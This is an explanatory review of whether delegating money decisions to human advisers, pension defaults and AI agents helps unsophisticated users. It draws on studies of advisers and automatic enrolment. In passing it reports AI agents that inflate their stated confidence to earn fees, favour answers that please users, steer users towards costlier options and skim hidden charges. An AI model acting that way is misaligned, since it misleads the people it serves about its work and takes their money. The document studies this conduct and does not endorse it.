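# Does delegating decisions to AI help or harm the least sophisticated users most?

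## What would it mean for delegation to help the least sophisticated most?

Delegation means letting someone or something else make a decision, or following a recommendation without working it out oneself. For decades, households have delegated money decisions to human advisers and to the funds that pension plans choose for members who express no preference. More recently, they have also used robo-advisers, which are rule-based online services that recommend or manage a portfolio. The newest option is an AI agent, an AI system that recommends or carries out actions for a user, such as buying, investing or negotiating. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes how users already connect inboxes, calendars and financial accounts to such agents and let them make choices that range from flights to insurance.

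Researchers disagree about whether delegation narrows or widens the gap between people who decide well and people who decide badly. Some argue that people who decide badly have the most to gain, because even a mediocre agent improves on a poor choice but hardly improves on a good one. Others argue that someone who cannot tell a good investment from a bad one probably cannot tell a good agent from a bad one either, and so will keep using an agent that serves them poorly. *Agentic Literacy Debt* (2026) shares this second concern, arguing that no public course in AI literacy teaches users to anticipate, monitor or contest what an agent does for them, and that users bear the consequences rather than the organisations that deploy the agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) calls large-scale delegation to AI a new source of inequality. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026)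 cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones, but also expects agents to reduce the power that online platforms have over their users. It leaves open whether the new inequality would be worse than the existing inequality.

A novice can be the easiest customer to exploit and still be better off delegating, so the dispute is about how large the benefits and harms are. Settling it requires a definition of sophistication, an estimate of how much people lose by making bad decisions themselves, and a way to compare that loss with the harm a bad agent does.

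### Who counts as unsophisticated

An unsophisticated user is someone who makes harmful mistakes when deciding alone and has trouble judging a product or an adviser. Researchers mostly observe the mistakes, or a trait that predicts them, and infer from this that the user has trouble judging advisers.

*Measuring the Financial Sophistication of Households* (Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, 2009) defines financial sophistication as a household's ability to avoid investment mistakes. Its index covers three mistakes visible in Swedish tax records. The first is underdiversification, holding too few assets or assets that are too similar, and so taking risk that earns no reward. The second is inertia, letting the share of wealth in risky assets drift as markets move. The third is the disposition effect, the habit of selling shares that have risen and keeping shares that have fallen. The index is the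 single combination of household traits that best predicts all three. It rises strongly with financial wealth and household size, and less strongly with education.

The index describes groups much better than it describes individuals, and many rich graduates hold bad portfolios. It accounted for about 6% of the variation between households in underdiversification and about 2% in the disposition effect. A household that made one of the mistakes was only slightly more likely to make another.

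Other studies test people directly. *How Does Household Portfolio Diversification Vary with Financial Literacy and Financial Advice?* (von Gaudecker, 2015) scored Dutch savers on four simple sums worded in financial terms and one question on why money now is worth more than the same money later. This score measures numeracy, and adding wider financial knowledge did little to improve its prediction of bad portfolios. Wealth, education, test scores and past mistakes identify overlapping but different groups of people, so a finding about "the unsophisticated" under one measure may not hold under another.

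### What mistakes cost

The usual yardstick for a badly built portfolio is return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. To compute it, a researcher measures how much a household's portfolio swings in value, mixes a broad share index with cash until the mixture swings by the same amount, and subtracts the household's expected return from that of the mixture. The result breaks down into a product:

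return loss = S(index) × risky share × volatility × [1 − S(household) ÷ S(index)]

S is the Sharpe ratio, the expected return above cash per unit of risk. The risky share is the fraction of the household's financial wealth held outside cash, and volatility is how much the value of that fraction fluctuates in a year. The bracket measures how inefficient the portfolio is, and the terms before it measure how exposed the household is to that inefficiency.

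Calvet, Campbell and Sodini (2007), in *Down or Out*, applied this to a random sample of 100,000 Swedish households at the end of 2002. The median investor lost 1.17% a year (about $131) against a world share index hedged for currency movements, but only 0.30% (about $33) against the unhedged version, which ordinary savers could match more easily. But one investor in twenty lost at least 5% a year against the hedged index.

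In the same data, richer and better educated Swedes held more efficient portfolios but had larger return losses than less sophisticated investors. This is because they put more of their wealth at risk, and the formula for return loss multiplies inefficiency by risk. Less sophisticated investors had inefficient but small portfolios, perhaps because they knew their limits.

Return loss also leaves out households that stay out of the market, since those holding only cash have no diversification to get wrong. These made up 38% of Swedish households and tended to have less wealth and education. Calvet and colleagues put the cost of staying out at 4.3% a year if these households would have invested efficiently, and at 2.3% if they would have invested as badly as similar households that did invest. On the same assumptions, an agent that invested for such a household at the same cautious level of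 risk as those similar households, but diversified properly, would raise its expected return by about 3.8% a year. Much of that increase is compensation for bearing risk, so it overstates the improvement in welfare.

The same caution applies to any gap in outcomes, such as returns or wealth, between sophisticated and unsophisticated users. Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2015) found in *Rich Pickings?* that the top 1% of Swedish households earned about 4% a year more on their financial wealth than the median household. Most of the difference was compensation for taking more risk, and skill contributed little. A perfect agent that respected each client's appetite for risk would leave much of that gap in place.

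The Dutch evidence addresses the question more directly, because the survey recorded who made the decision. Von Gaudecker linked the shares and funds that households reported in 2005 and 2006 to those investments' return histories. Average return losses, in percentage points a year, were as follows.

| Main source of advice | Numeracy below median | Numeracy at or above median |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 1.00 | 0.56 |
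| Professional adviser | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Family or friends | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Only people with weak numeracy who decided alone did clearly worse than the rest. Among households that took advice, numeracy made no detectable difference. The sample is small (274 observations, with a standard error of 0.24 on the figure of 1.00), and losses were uneven. Across all the investors surveyed, they averaged about half a point a year or less in each of the lower four fifths and 1.8 points in the worst fifth.

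The table does not isolate the effect of advice, because people who ask for help may differ from people who refuse it. Von Gaudecker also cites an experiment in which investors ignored advice they had not asked for. He thinks overconfidence most likely explains the poor results of savers with weak numeracy who relied on themselves, since they rated their own knowledge highest among savers with weak numeracy. If he is right, many of the people who would gain most from delegating are the least inclined to do it.

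### From advice to agents that act

A delegate can help or harm more when it takes over more of the decision, and an adviser takes over the least. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model an AI consultant that can only talk, while the user keeps the power to act or veto. Even this consultant can serve the user badly. Developers typically judge it by the conversation and not by how things turned out, so its training favours advice that seems helpful at the time. The consultant may then emphasise a product's surprising features over its representative ones. The paper gives an example in which a rational user gains nothing from a consultant that supplies only accurate information.

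A default reaches even people who would never have consulted anyone, because it is the option a person gets by doing nothing. For example, an employer may place new staff in a target-date fund, which shifts from shares to bonds as a chosen retirement year approaches. Staff can still leave the fund, but they don't have to ask for help or follow it to be placed there.

An agent that acts goes further still, since it buys, trades or bargains and the user sees the result only afterwards, if at all. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) distinguishes recommending from acting in a model of online shopping. An assistant shortlists the two products that suit the shopper best and lets the shopper compare them, while an agent picks the better one. Letting the agent choose removes any errors the shopper would have made in comparing the two. Whether the shopper is better off also depends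 on how sellers change their prices in response.

Each increase in delegation gives the user fewer chances to spoil good advice, but also fewer chances to reject bad advice. Losing the chance to reject bad advice is serious for a skilled user, but less so for a novice whose vetoes would have been close to random.

### An accounting

Misalignment is a difference between what the agent pursues and what its user wants or would benefit from, whatever its cause. A sales commission can produce it, and so can a training process that rewards agreeable answers. With that term in hand, a user's gain from delegating comes to:

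gain = loss without the agent − [error that remains + misalignment cost × (1 − chance the user catches it)]

The loss without the agent depends on what the user would have done or received otherwise. The error that remains comes from the agent's own incompetence. "Catching" the misalignment means noticing it and avoiding the harm, whether by overriding the agent, bargaining or leaving. A group's average gain is the gain per user multiplied by uptake, the share of the group that uses the agent.

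In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a novice deciding alone loses 3.0 percentage points of return a year and an expert loses 0.5. An agent costs either of them 0.3 points through errors and skims another 1.0 for its maker through hidden charges. The expert has an 80% chance of catching the skim, and the novice has a 10% chance.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when deciding alone | 3.0 | 0.5 |
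| Agent's remaining error | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Expected cost of the skim | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Loss with the agent | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Gain from delegating | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The novice pays four and a half times as much in hidden charges as the expert but still gains 1.8 points, while the expert gains nothing. The agent therefore narrows the gap between them from 2.5 points to 0.7, even though it would look regressive to anyone who considered only who pays the hidden charges.

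The novice does better by delegating than alone as long as the agent skims less than 3.0 points a year. The expert's limit is 1.0, and the expert can be expected to stop delegating beyond it. Nothing would alert a novice that the skim had passed 3.0, so an agent could take 4.0 and leave the novice worse off than alone.

If the novice instead starts with a decent default that loses only 0.6 points a year, the same agent, with the same errors and skim, makes the novice worse off by 0.6 points a year. In this case, any skim above a third of a point does harm, because a good default has already removed most of the mistakes that an agent could have corrected.

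The example's starting loss of 3.0 is also severe, close to what the worst tenth of Swedish investors lost relative to the hedged index. The average Dutch household with weak numeracy that decided alone lost 1.00, and with that loss the agent in the example leaves its user 0.2 points worse off. If the skim were 0.3, the same household would gain about 0.4. A skim of that size is in the range of real charges, since von Gaudecker found that households with professional advisers paid about 0.3 points a year more in fund fees than other households. The case for delegation is therefore strong for the minority who make very large mistakes, but for the typical novice it depends on what the agent charges and conceals.

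The example assumes that the agent skims equally from both users, which need not be true. An agent that can recognise novices could take more from them. The opposite can also happen, since *Et Tu, Brute?* reports that some agents steer users they infer to be wealthy towards more expensive options.

Delegation can help individual novices more than individual experts and still widen the average gap between the groups if far fewer novices delegate. With the skim cut to 0.2, a novice who delegates gains 2.5 points and an expert who delegates gains 0.16. If 5% of novices and 90% of experts use the agent, novices gain about 0.13 points on average and experts about 0.14, so the gap grows slightly.

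Delegation can also narrow the gap in returns while widening the gap in wealth. If that novice has $5,000 and the expert has $500,000, the novice's gain of 2.5 points is worth about $126 a year and the expert's gain of 0.16 points is worth $800. In the Swedish data, half of the households outside the risky markets had no more than $1,270 in financial wealth, and a 2.3% return on that is only $29 a year. Returns are the better guide to whether an agent serves its users well, but wealth inequality depends on dollars, and small savers will rarely catch up through better investing alone.

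### When a misaligned agent is still worth using

Decision theorists have found a similar trade-off. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) observe that people can sensibly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, if the advisers know enough more than they do. They ask when a rational person should delegate under uncertainty about an agent's accuracy, values and reach (the range of decisions available to it). Being willing to hand over any decision requires near-perfect alignment, but handing over one kind of decision can be rational even when the agent is badly misaligned, if its competence or reach more than makes up for the misalignment.

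In one of their examples, better information does not quite make up for different aims. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2.0 to her on average, so she always opens it when she decides herself. Bob has better information because he first learns one value that is not in the box. If he shared Alice's aims, his choices would earn her about 2.3 on average. But Bob values opening differently, adding 4 to every payoff half the time and subtracting 3 the other half. His choices therefore earn her about 1.9, slightly less than the 2.0 she gets on her own, so she should keep the decision.

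Suppose instead that Alice were too nervous ever to open a box. Alone she would get nothing, and the same misaligned Bob would be worth 1.9 to her. Bob's faults are the same, but her alternative is worse. This is the main reason to expect that imperfect agents could help the least sophisticated most. However, the theory assumes that users can form sensible estimates of the agent's competence and values, which unsophisticated users are by definition bad at. It shows that delegating can be right for them, but doesn't give them a way to know when it is.

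The accounting above also overstates how well experts do, because it assumes that a skilled user can avoid all the harm from misalignment. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its model, an agent reports how confident it is that it will succeed at a task, the user decides whether to pay it to do the work, and the agent earns its fee whether or not it succeeds. The researchers put an LLM in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success each time. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

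They then calculated how much this reporting would hurt two simulated users. The naive user, who took every report at face value, lost 68% of the value an honest agent would have added. No user could have recovered 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer carried the information needed to decide well. Even a user who understood exactly how the agent inflated its confidence would still have lost about 48%, some 20 percentage points less than the naive user.

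In the same calculations, if every agent inflates its confidence, a naive user would do better with no agent when fewer than about 64% of agents are highly able. Once that share passes 73%, the naive user does better than a strategic user whose prior beliefs about the agents are wrong, because the strategic user turns down agents worth hiring.

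## How well did human financial advisers serve unsophisticated clients?

AI advice would replace some human advice and reach savers who currently get none. Economists have studied human advisers using undercover clients, disciplinary records, brokerage accounts and a pension plan that stopped offering brokers to new members. Most of their findings are unfavorable to advisers, although an adviser who recommends expensive funds may still help a client who would otherwise hold only cash.

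### The advice gap

In 2010, 56% of US households sought advice from a financial professional, according to a survey cited in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016).

Advisers struggle to make money from small accounts, because an hour of their time costs the same whether the client has $5,000 or $500,000. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) studied a large sample of Canadian advisers and their clients, in which the median client had 23,500 Canadian dollars invested. An adviser who charged that client 1% a year would earn 235 dollars, which might pay for an hour or two of work. UK policymakers use the term "advice gap" for people who would benefit from advice but cannot get it at a price they would pay.

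Commissions used to make this problem less visible. An adviser who earns commission on the funds they sell can advise clients without billing them, because the clients pay through the fund's charges. But commissions also reward advisers for choosing the funds that pay them the most. Linnainmaa and colleagues recount that Australia banned commissions in 2012 and the UK in 2013.

An adviser's time costs just as much when commissions are banned. If the adviser charges a £500 fee instead, that is 10% of a £5,000 portfolio but only 0.1% of a £500,000 one. Small savers are therefore the most likely to be left without advice, and the UK's newer rules on "targeted support" are meant to reach some of them. How much these savers lose depends on how good the advice would have been.

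### Advice that paid the adviser

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors present financial advisers with portfolios chosen so that good advice would sometimes earn the adviser money and sometimes not. One portfolio chased returns, following whatever had recently risen. Another held a lot of stock in a single company, and a third held cheap index funds, which track a market. An honest adviser would have corrected the first two portfolios and left the index funds alone. An adviser interested only in fees would have encouraged the return chasing and replaced the index funds with something more expensive.

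The advisers behaved much more like the second kind. They encouraged return chasing and recommended actively managed funds, whose managers charge more for trying to beat the market. They did this even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio, so following the advice could leave such a client worse off than getting none. But the study measured what advisers recommended, and real clients might have ignored some of it.

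Competition does not necessarily drive out less honest advisers. Schoar argued in a statement to the US House Oversight Committee that poorly informed customers make it harder for honest advisers to compete, because less honest rivals can attract those customers with exaggerated claims.

Recommending an expensive fund is usually legal. To measure outright misconduct, Egan and colleagues collected the records of about 1.2 million people who worked as registered advisers in the US between 2005 and 2015. They counted only six of the 23 kinds of disclosure on those records as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. In the published version of their study (2019), 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. About a third of the advisers with misconduct records were repeat offenders.

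About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year. Their new firms tended to employ more advisers with misconduct records and to be less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct. These firms can survive because many customers never check disciplinary records, even though they are public. Egan and colleagues suggest that unsophisticated customers may not know that the records exist or how to read them. Some firms could then specialise in these customers while others use a clean reputation to attract sophisticated ones.

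Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Among firms that reported their client types, the share of advisers with misconduct records was 3.4 percentage points higher at firms serving ordinary savers. In counties below the median for both income and college education, 1.07% of advisers committed misconduct each year, compared with 0.90% in counties above the median for both. But misconduct was also more common in wealthier counties, perhaps because there was more money to take. The records may also understate the harm to unsophisticated clients, since a customer has to notice a problem before disputing it.

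### Advisers who made the same mistakes themselves

Banning commissions improves advice only if advisers know of something better to recommend. Linnainmaa and colleagues checked whether they did by looking at how advisers invested their own money, using data from two Canadian firms on 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013. Advisers who recommended expensive funds only for the commission should have held cheaper ones themselves.

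Advisers invested their own money much as they invested their clients'. The funds in advisers' own portfolios charged an average of 2.43% a year, slightly more than the 2.36% their clients paid. Advisers also chased returns and diversified poorly. After fees, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they could have by tracking markets at a similar level of risk.

Most of these advisers seem to have believed what they were telling people. They kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when holding these funds could no longer help them persuade clients to buy them. The average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients' portfolios.

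Clients took on their advisers' mistakes. Linnainmaa and colleagues found in a 2016 draft that client traits such as age, income and financial knowledge explained only about 1% of the differences in return chasing between clients. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 16.5%. To check that advisers were causing the behaviour rather than attracting clients who already shared it, the researchers followed clients who changed advisers because theirs had died or retired. These cases confirmed that advisers influenced how their clients invested. In the 2018 draft, clients of advisers whose own investment performance ranked in the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points less than clients of advisers in the top tenth.

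Honest mistakes are harder for a client to catch than conflicts of interest. A cautious client might ask whether the adviser owns the recommended fund, and many of these advisers could truthfully have said yes. Only a client who knew more about funds than the adviser could have discovered the mistake. In the accounting above, this harm is part of the agent's remaining error, so removing the agent's conflicts of interest would not reduce it.

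Commissions could still matter indirectly, since firms that earn them have a reason to hire people who sincerely believe in expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the advisers they studied ran their own franchises and the firms did little to select them. But the two firms in the study made up about 5% of their part of the Canadian market, and conflicts of interest may matter more elsewhere.

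### Free advice that few people followed

High costs, conflicts of interest and mistaken advisers all limit the supply of good advice. A 2024 review by Reuter and Schoar, *Demand-Side and Supply-Side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, distinguishes these limits from demand-side ones, where people could get good advice but don't want it or don't act on it.

Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012), in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, studied a large German brokerage that removed most of the supply problems by offering unbiased advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. According to *Good Financial Advice* (2011), a summary by the same researchers, the advice was free and came from portfolio software similar in purpose to later robo-advisers. The brokerage earned no commission on it. Staff emailed the customers and then phoned those who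 had not replied.

The advice would have cut German stocks from 52% of clients' portfolios to 31% and sharply raised the share of well-diversified index funds.

About 5% of the customers accepted the offer. They were more likely to be male and tended to be older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated than those who did not. Customers with the worst past performance were less likely to accept. Most of those who accepted followed none of the recommendations, and more than a third traded against them. Fewer than 2.5% of the customers who received the offer therefore acted on any of the advice.

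The same summary reports that performance improved most for the least sophisticated investors, who were also less likely to accept the offer.

It is less clear why people ignored free advice they had agreed to receive. The researchers suggest that following it in full may have seemed too complicated, since it would have meant replacing about 75% of the average portfolio. But these customers already replaced about 70% of their portfolios every year, so they were not avoiding trades in general. They may not have trusted the advice, or may have preferred their own ideas. They were also active brokerage customers, and people who enjoy choosing investments may be unusually reluctant to let someone else do it.

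The researchers concluded that supplying unbiased advice is necessary but not sufficient. The UK's commission ban and minimum qualifications for advisers, for example, can improve the advice people receive, but they don't make anyone seek it out or follow it.

### Brokers compared with a default fund

*Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (Chalmers and Reuter, 2020) estimates what brokers' clients would have done without brokers, using data from a retirement plan for Oregon's public universities. Until October 2007, new members could choose a firm whose brokers met them and recommended investments, or a firm that left them to choose investments from a menu. From November 2007, new members could no longer choose the firm with brokers, but they could still choose the one with the menu or a new firm whose default investment was a target-date fund.

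Before the change, members were more likely to choose a broker if they were younger, lower paid or less educated, and less likely if they worked in an economics department or business school. In the German study, by contrast, the wealthier and more sophisticated customers accepted advice. This may be because everyone joining the Oregon plan had to choose a firm, whereas the German customers could ignore an email.

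Chalmers and Reuter used these traits to predict which later members would have wanted a broker. Once brokers were unavailable, 47.5% of the quarter most likely to have wanted one put their contributions in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of the quarter least likely. A target-date fund was therefore the realistic alternative for many brokers' clients. In a 2018 draft, they compared what brokers' clients earned from 1999 to 2009 with what those clients would have earned in the target-date fund for their age.

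| | Brokers' clients | Target-date funds |
|---|---|---|
| Return after fees, % a year | 1.85 | 4.83 |
| Volatility of monthly returns, % | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Beta | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the share market, so a portfolio with a beta of 0.85 would be expected to fall 8.5% when the market falls 10%. Brokers' clients took slightly more risk and earned about three percentage points less a year.

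Some of the brokers' shortfall against the target-date funds was luck, because the funds had less exposure to the market early in the period and more later, which raised their returns. After adjusting for risk, the researchers estimated the shortfall at 2.11 percentage points a year. Broker fees, which averaged 0.90% a year, accounted for roughly half of the underperformance, and the rest came from the investments themselves. The target-date funds held actively managed funds, so they were not especially cheap, and a low-cost default might have beaten the brokers by more.

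Members who had chosen their own investments also did worse than the target-date funds, by 1.65 percentage points a year, though they took less risk. A target-date default could therefore have raised returns for many people who had never wanted advice.

The plan's members worked at universities, and 90% of the brokers' clients answered all four questions on a financial literacy test correctly, so the members were not typical novices. People who know less might gain more from a broker, but they might also gain more from a good default, which would not require them to judge the broker.

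### Getting clients to invest and stay invested

Advisers may be worth their fees if they persuade people who would otherwise hold only cash to invest. Chalmers and Reuter tested a 2015 model by the economists Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, who call trusted advisers "money doctors". In the model, clients who are too nervous to buy shares alone will buy them with an adviser they trust. They then earn the higher returns that shares usually bring and give up part of the gain in fees.

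The Oregon plan offers some support for this. Before November 2007, the firm without brokers put undecided members in a money market fund, which is close to holding cash. Among members whose traits suggested they would want a broker, Chalmers and Reuter compared those who used one with those who did not. The brokers' clients had a beta 0.20 higher, so brokers do seem to have led people to take more market risk.

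If shares are expected to earn five percentage points a year more than cash, the extra market risk (0.20 of beta) adds about one percentage point a year to a client's expected return. The average broker fee of 0.90% would take nearly all of that gain, and the client would still bear the extra risk.

The calculation looks much better for someone who would otherwise have held only cash. Moving from cash to a beta of 0.85, the average for brokers' clients, would add more than four percentage points a year to expected return before costs, so even an expensive broker could leave the client with a higher expected return. But according to the 2018 draft, only about 10% of the members who invested without a broker stayed in the money market fund, so this benefit probably applied to a minority.

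Advisers may also stop clients from selling in a crash, but this is harder to believe given that the advisers in the audit study encouraged return chasing and the Canadian advisers chased returns with their own savings. *Trading on Advice* (Hackethal, Inderst and Meyer, 2010) found that clients of a German bank who relied heavily on its advisers traded substantially more than other clients. *The Impact of Financial Advice on Trade Performance and Behavioral Biases* (Hoechle, Ruenzi and colleagues, 2017) found that a Swiss bank's advisers reduced some of their clients' biases, but also made their share trading less profitable, and the reduction in biases did not make up for this.

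Reassurance also takes time, and an adviser is unlikely to give much of it to a client with a small account. The Oregon comparison covers the crash of 2008, so the returns of brokers' clients already reflect much of any benefit from brokers preventing panic selling. The figures for target-date funds assume that members would have stayed invested throughout, which some might not have done. As a rough estimate, the brokers would have matched the funds after adjusting for risk only if their clients, had they held the funds instead, would have lost about two percentage points a year by selling them at bad times.

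## Whom did automatic enrolment in pensions help?

Few customers of the German brokerage benefited from its free advice, because they had to accept the offer and then act on it. Automatic enrolment in a pension removes both steps. The employer sets a default savings rate and investment for new staff, so a worker who does nothing delegates both decisions.

Most of the evidence comes from the American 401(k) plan, a workplace account into which employees pay a share of their salary. Many employers add a matching contribution, such as 50 cents for each dollar the employee puts in, up to a limit. Employees traditionally had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer enrols them at a default contribution rate and in a default fund unless they opt out. Automatic escalation then raises the rate, typically by one percentage point of pay a year up to a cap, unless they refuse. *Smaller than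 We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) reports that US law now requires both features in most new 401(k) plans, and that countries including Italy, New Zealand and the UK have introduced automatic enrolment nationally.

Setting a default saving rate is harder in one respect than giving investment advice. Almost everyone benefits from diversification, but the right saving rate depends on a person's debts, family and future earnings, which the employer mostly doesn't know. A single rate will be wrong for many employees even if the employer means well.

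### Why people keep the default

Opting out usually takes little effort, yet many people stay at the default for years. Earlier economists could explain this only by assuming that opting out felt as bad as losing thousands of dollars. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) estimates the cost at about $250. The estimate is lower because workers who save too little now can save more later. A few years at the wrong rate therefore cost them little, so a modest amount of hassle is enough to explain why they don't opt out.

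Procrastination also plays a part. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Automatic enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. Further experiments suggested that the default had this effect mainly because of the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans and because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. Someone with present bias can intend to change the rate next month and still be at the default years later.

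Workers may also take the default as advice from an employer who has presumably looked into it. This might explain why employees at three large US companies moved away from the default contribution rate faster than from the default fund (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004, *For Better or for Worse*). Most people have some idea of how much they can afford to save, but fewer have a view on funds.

The risk from a bad default depends on why people stay in it. Those who stay only because switching is a hassle will leave once the default costs them enough, but those who trust it or keep putting off the decision may stay anyway.

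### Who joined, and at what rate

The economists Madrian and Shea published an early study of automatic enrolment in 2001, using records from a US health services company. As Choi and colleagues recount, automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees by 48 percentage points. It worked especially well for employees who were young, lower-paid, Black or Hispanic, the groups least likely to join a plan that required them to sign up.

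*For Better or for Worse* followed that company for longer and also studied an office equipment company and a food company. With automatic enrolment, more than 85% of employees participated, however long they had worked there. Without it, 26% to 43% had joined after six months and 57% to 69% after three years. Many of the workers whom automatic enrolment brought in would therefore have joined eventually, and they gained a few extra years of saving.

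The default rates were only 2% or 3% of pay, and they led some workers to contribute less than they would otherwise have chosen. At the office equipment company, where the default was 2%, employees with about three and a half to four years of service contributed as follows.

| Contribution rate | Joined the company before automatic enrolment (%) | Joined after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.3 | 8.3 |
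| Below 2% | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 2%, the default | 10.7 | 45.8 |
| Above 2% | 53.2 | 44.3 |

Automatic enrolment cut the share of employees saving nothing by 27 percentage points, but it also cut the share saving more than 2% of pay by about 9 points. The company matched contributions up to 6% of pay with 67 cents of its own stock per dollar, so a worker who stayed at 2% but would otherwise have contributed 6% lost matching contributions worth about 2.7% of pay each year. At the health services company, by contrast, the share contributing above the default was similar with and without automatic enrolment after the first year. Most of the people at its default would otherwise have saved nothing.

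These opposing effects left average balances roughly unchanged but made them more equal. Before automatic enrolment, an employee at the 25th percentile of balances had nothing in the plan. Afterwards, the 25th-percentile balance at the start of the 24th month was 4.3% of a year's pay at the office equipment company and 7.3% at the health services company. Balances near the top barely changed at the first company and fell slightly at the second.

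Lower-paid participants were also the most likely to stay at the default. Among employees who joined the office equipment company after automatic enrolment began, those in the bottom third by pay were initially 30 to 33 percentage points more likely to be at the default than those in the top third. The gap was 19 to 24 points at the health services company and 50 to 55 points at the food company. Lower-paid workers therefore gained the most from being in the plan, but were also the most exposed to a badly chosen default contribution rate.

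Some employers chose low default contribution rates because they feared that higher ones would drive people out, but they could apparently have doubled a 3% rate without losing many savers. A chart in *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that participation reached about 95% within two months under a 6% default and was nearly as high under a 3% default.

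### How much of the extra saving lasted

The early studies mostly followed people who stayed in the same job for a few years. Over a working life, people who were not automatically enrolled have time to catch up, and those who were enrolled can spend what they saved.

Choukhmane examined more than 100 US plans and a representative sample of people in the UK. He found that automatic enrolment had the usual large effects after 12 months but much smaller ones after 36. By then the average increase in saving was modest, although savings were significantly more equal. In an earlier version of his study, which Choi and colleagues cite, among workers who stayed at a firm, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year, because colleagues who had not been automatically enrolled caught up by choosing higher rates.

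The same version found that automatically enrolled workers became less likely to save at their next job if the new employer required them to sign up, but not if it also enrolled them automatically. Workers whose first employer decides for them may therefore be no better at deciding alone later, and may need a default at every job.

*Smaller than We Thought?* attempts to account for job changes directly. It covers nine US firms that introduced automatic enrolment, escalation or both between 2005 and 2011. Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 people who started work in the year after the change with 55,937 who started in the year before. They built up a hypothetical balance for each worker, measured as a fraction of annual salary, using the worker's actual contribution rates and a constant investment return of 5% a year:

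balance = last month's balance × 1.05^(1/12) + contribution rate × (1 + match rate × vested share) ÷ 12

The vested share is the part of the employer's contributions that a worker keeps when they leave, which often depends on how long they have stayed. The researchers then subtracted estimated withdrawals and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the final balance. The difference between the two groups' average rates is the long-run effect, assuming workers behave the same way in every later job and their later employers offer similar plans.

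Automatic enrolment alone raised this rate by 0.6% of income, and adding escalation to an existing automatic plan raised it by 0.2%. Introducing both together raised it by 0.8%. The average effect across all nine firms was 0.6% of income. A calculation based on early studies, using first-year contributions and assuming that 85% of workers accepted escalation, would have given 2.6%.

Catching up explains part of the difference, and workers' refusal of escalation explains more. In a wider sample of 21 plans, 43% of workers accepted their first scheduled increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance was around 60%. When the researchers assumed acceptance rates that high, the estimated effect of introducing both policies rose only to 1.1% of income.

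Much of the remaining difference arose when people left their jobs. Depending on the firm, 43% to 90% of employees left within five years. Some forfeited unvested employer contributions, and departing workers withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash.

Small savers were especially likely to drop out of the pension system this way. If a departing worker's account held less than $1,000, the employer could close it without the worker's consent and send a cheque. At the lowest-paying firm in the study, the average starting salary was about $23,400, so a worker contributing 3% of that would have put in about $700 in a year before any employer match. Automatic enrolment created more of these small accounts. Among workers who left with money in the plan, the average share of the balance withdrawn was 9 percentage points higher for those who joined under the automatic policies.

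Workers who cash out when they leave a job still get some benefit, since they get their money back, possibly when they need it most. But they owe income tax on it, and those under 59½ usually pay a further 10% penalty. *Smaller than We Thought?* counts the withdrawn money as lost because it measures retirement saving, so it understates how much automatic enrolment helped workers who were glad to have the cash.

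The nine-firm averages also don't show how the long-run gain divides between low and high earners. In a 2019 draft, Choukhmane estimated a model on 34 US plans and predicted that automatic enrolment would have a negligible long-run effect on wealth except for people with the lowest lifetime earnings. If pay is a rough proxy for sophistication, this supports the view that defaults help the least sophisticated most. However, a later version of the model let workers withdraw pension money only while unemployed, not when they moved straight from one job to another. If the 2019 model made the same assumption, its prediction may overstate how much low earners keep.

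Even a lasting increase in pension saving does not make someone richer by the same amount if they save less elsewhere or borrow more. *Borrowing to Save?* (2022), by some of the same researchers, studied automatic enrolment of the US Army's civilian employees. As Choi and colleagues summarise it, enrolment had no statistically significant effect on credit scores, financial distress or debt other than car loans and mortgages. A much larger 2024 study found that extra unsecured debt offset about 20% of the pension savings that automatic enrolment created. It also found that automatically enrolled workers were more likely to have a mortgage but less likely to fall into financial distress.

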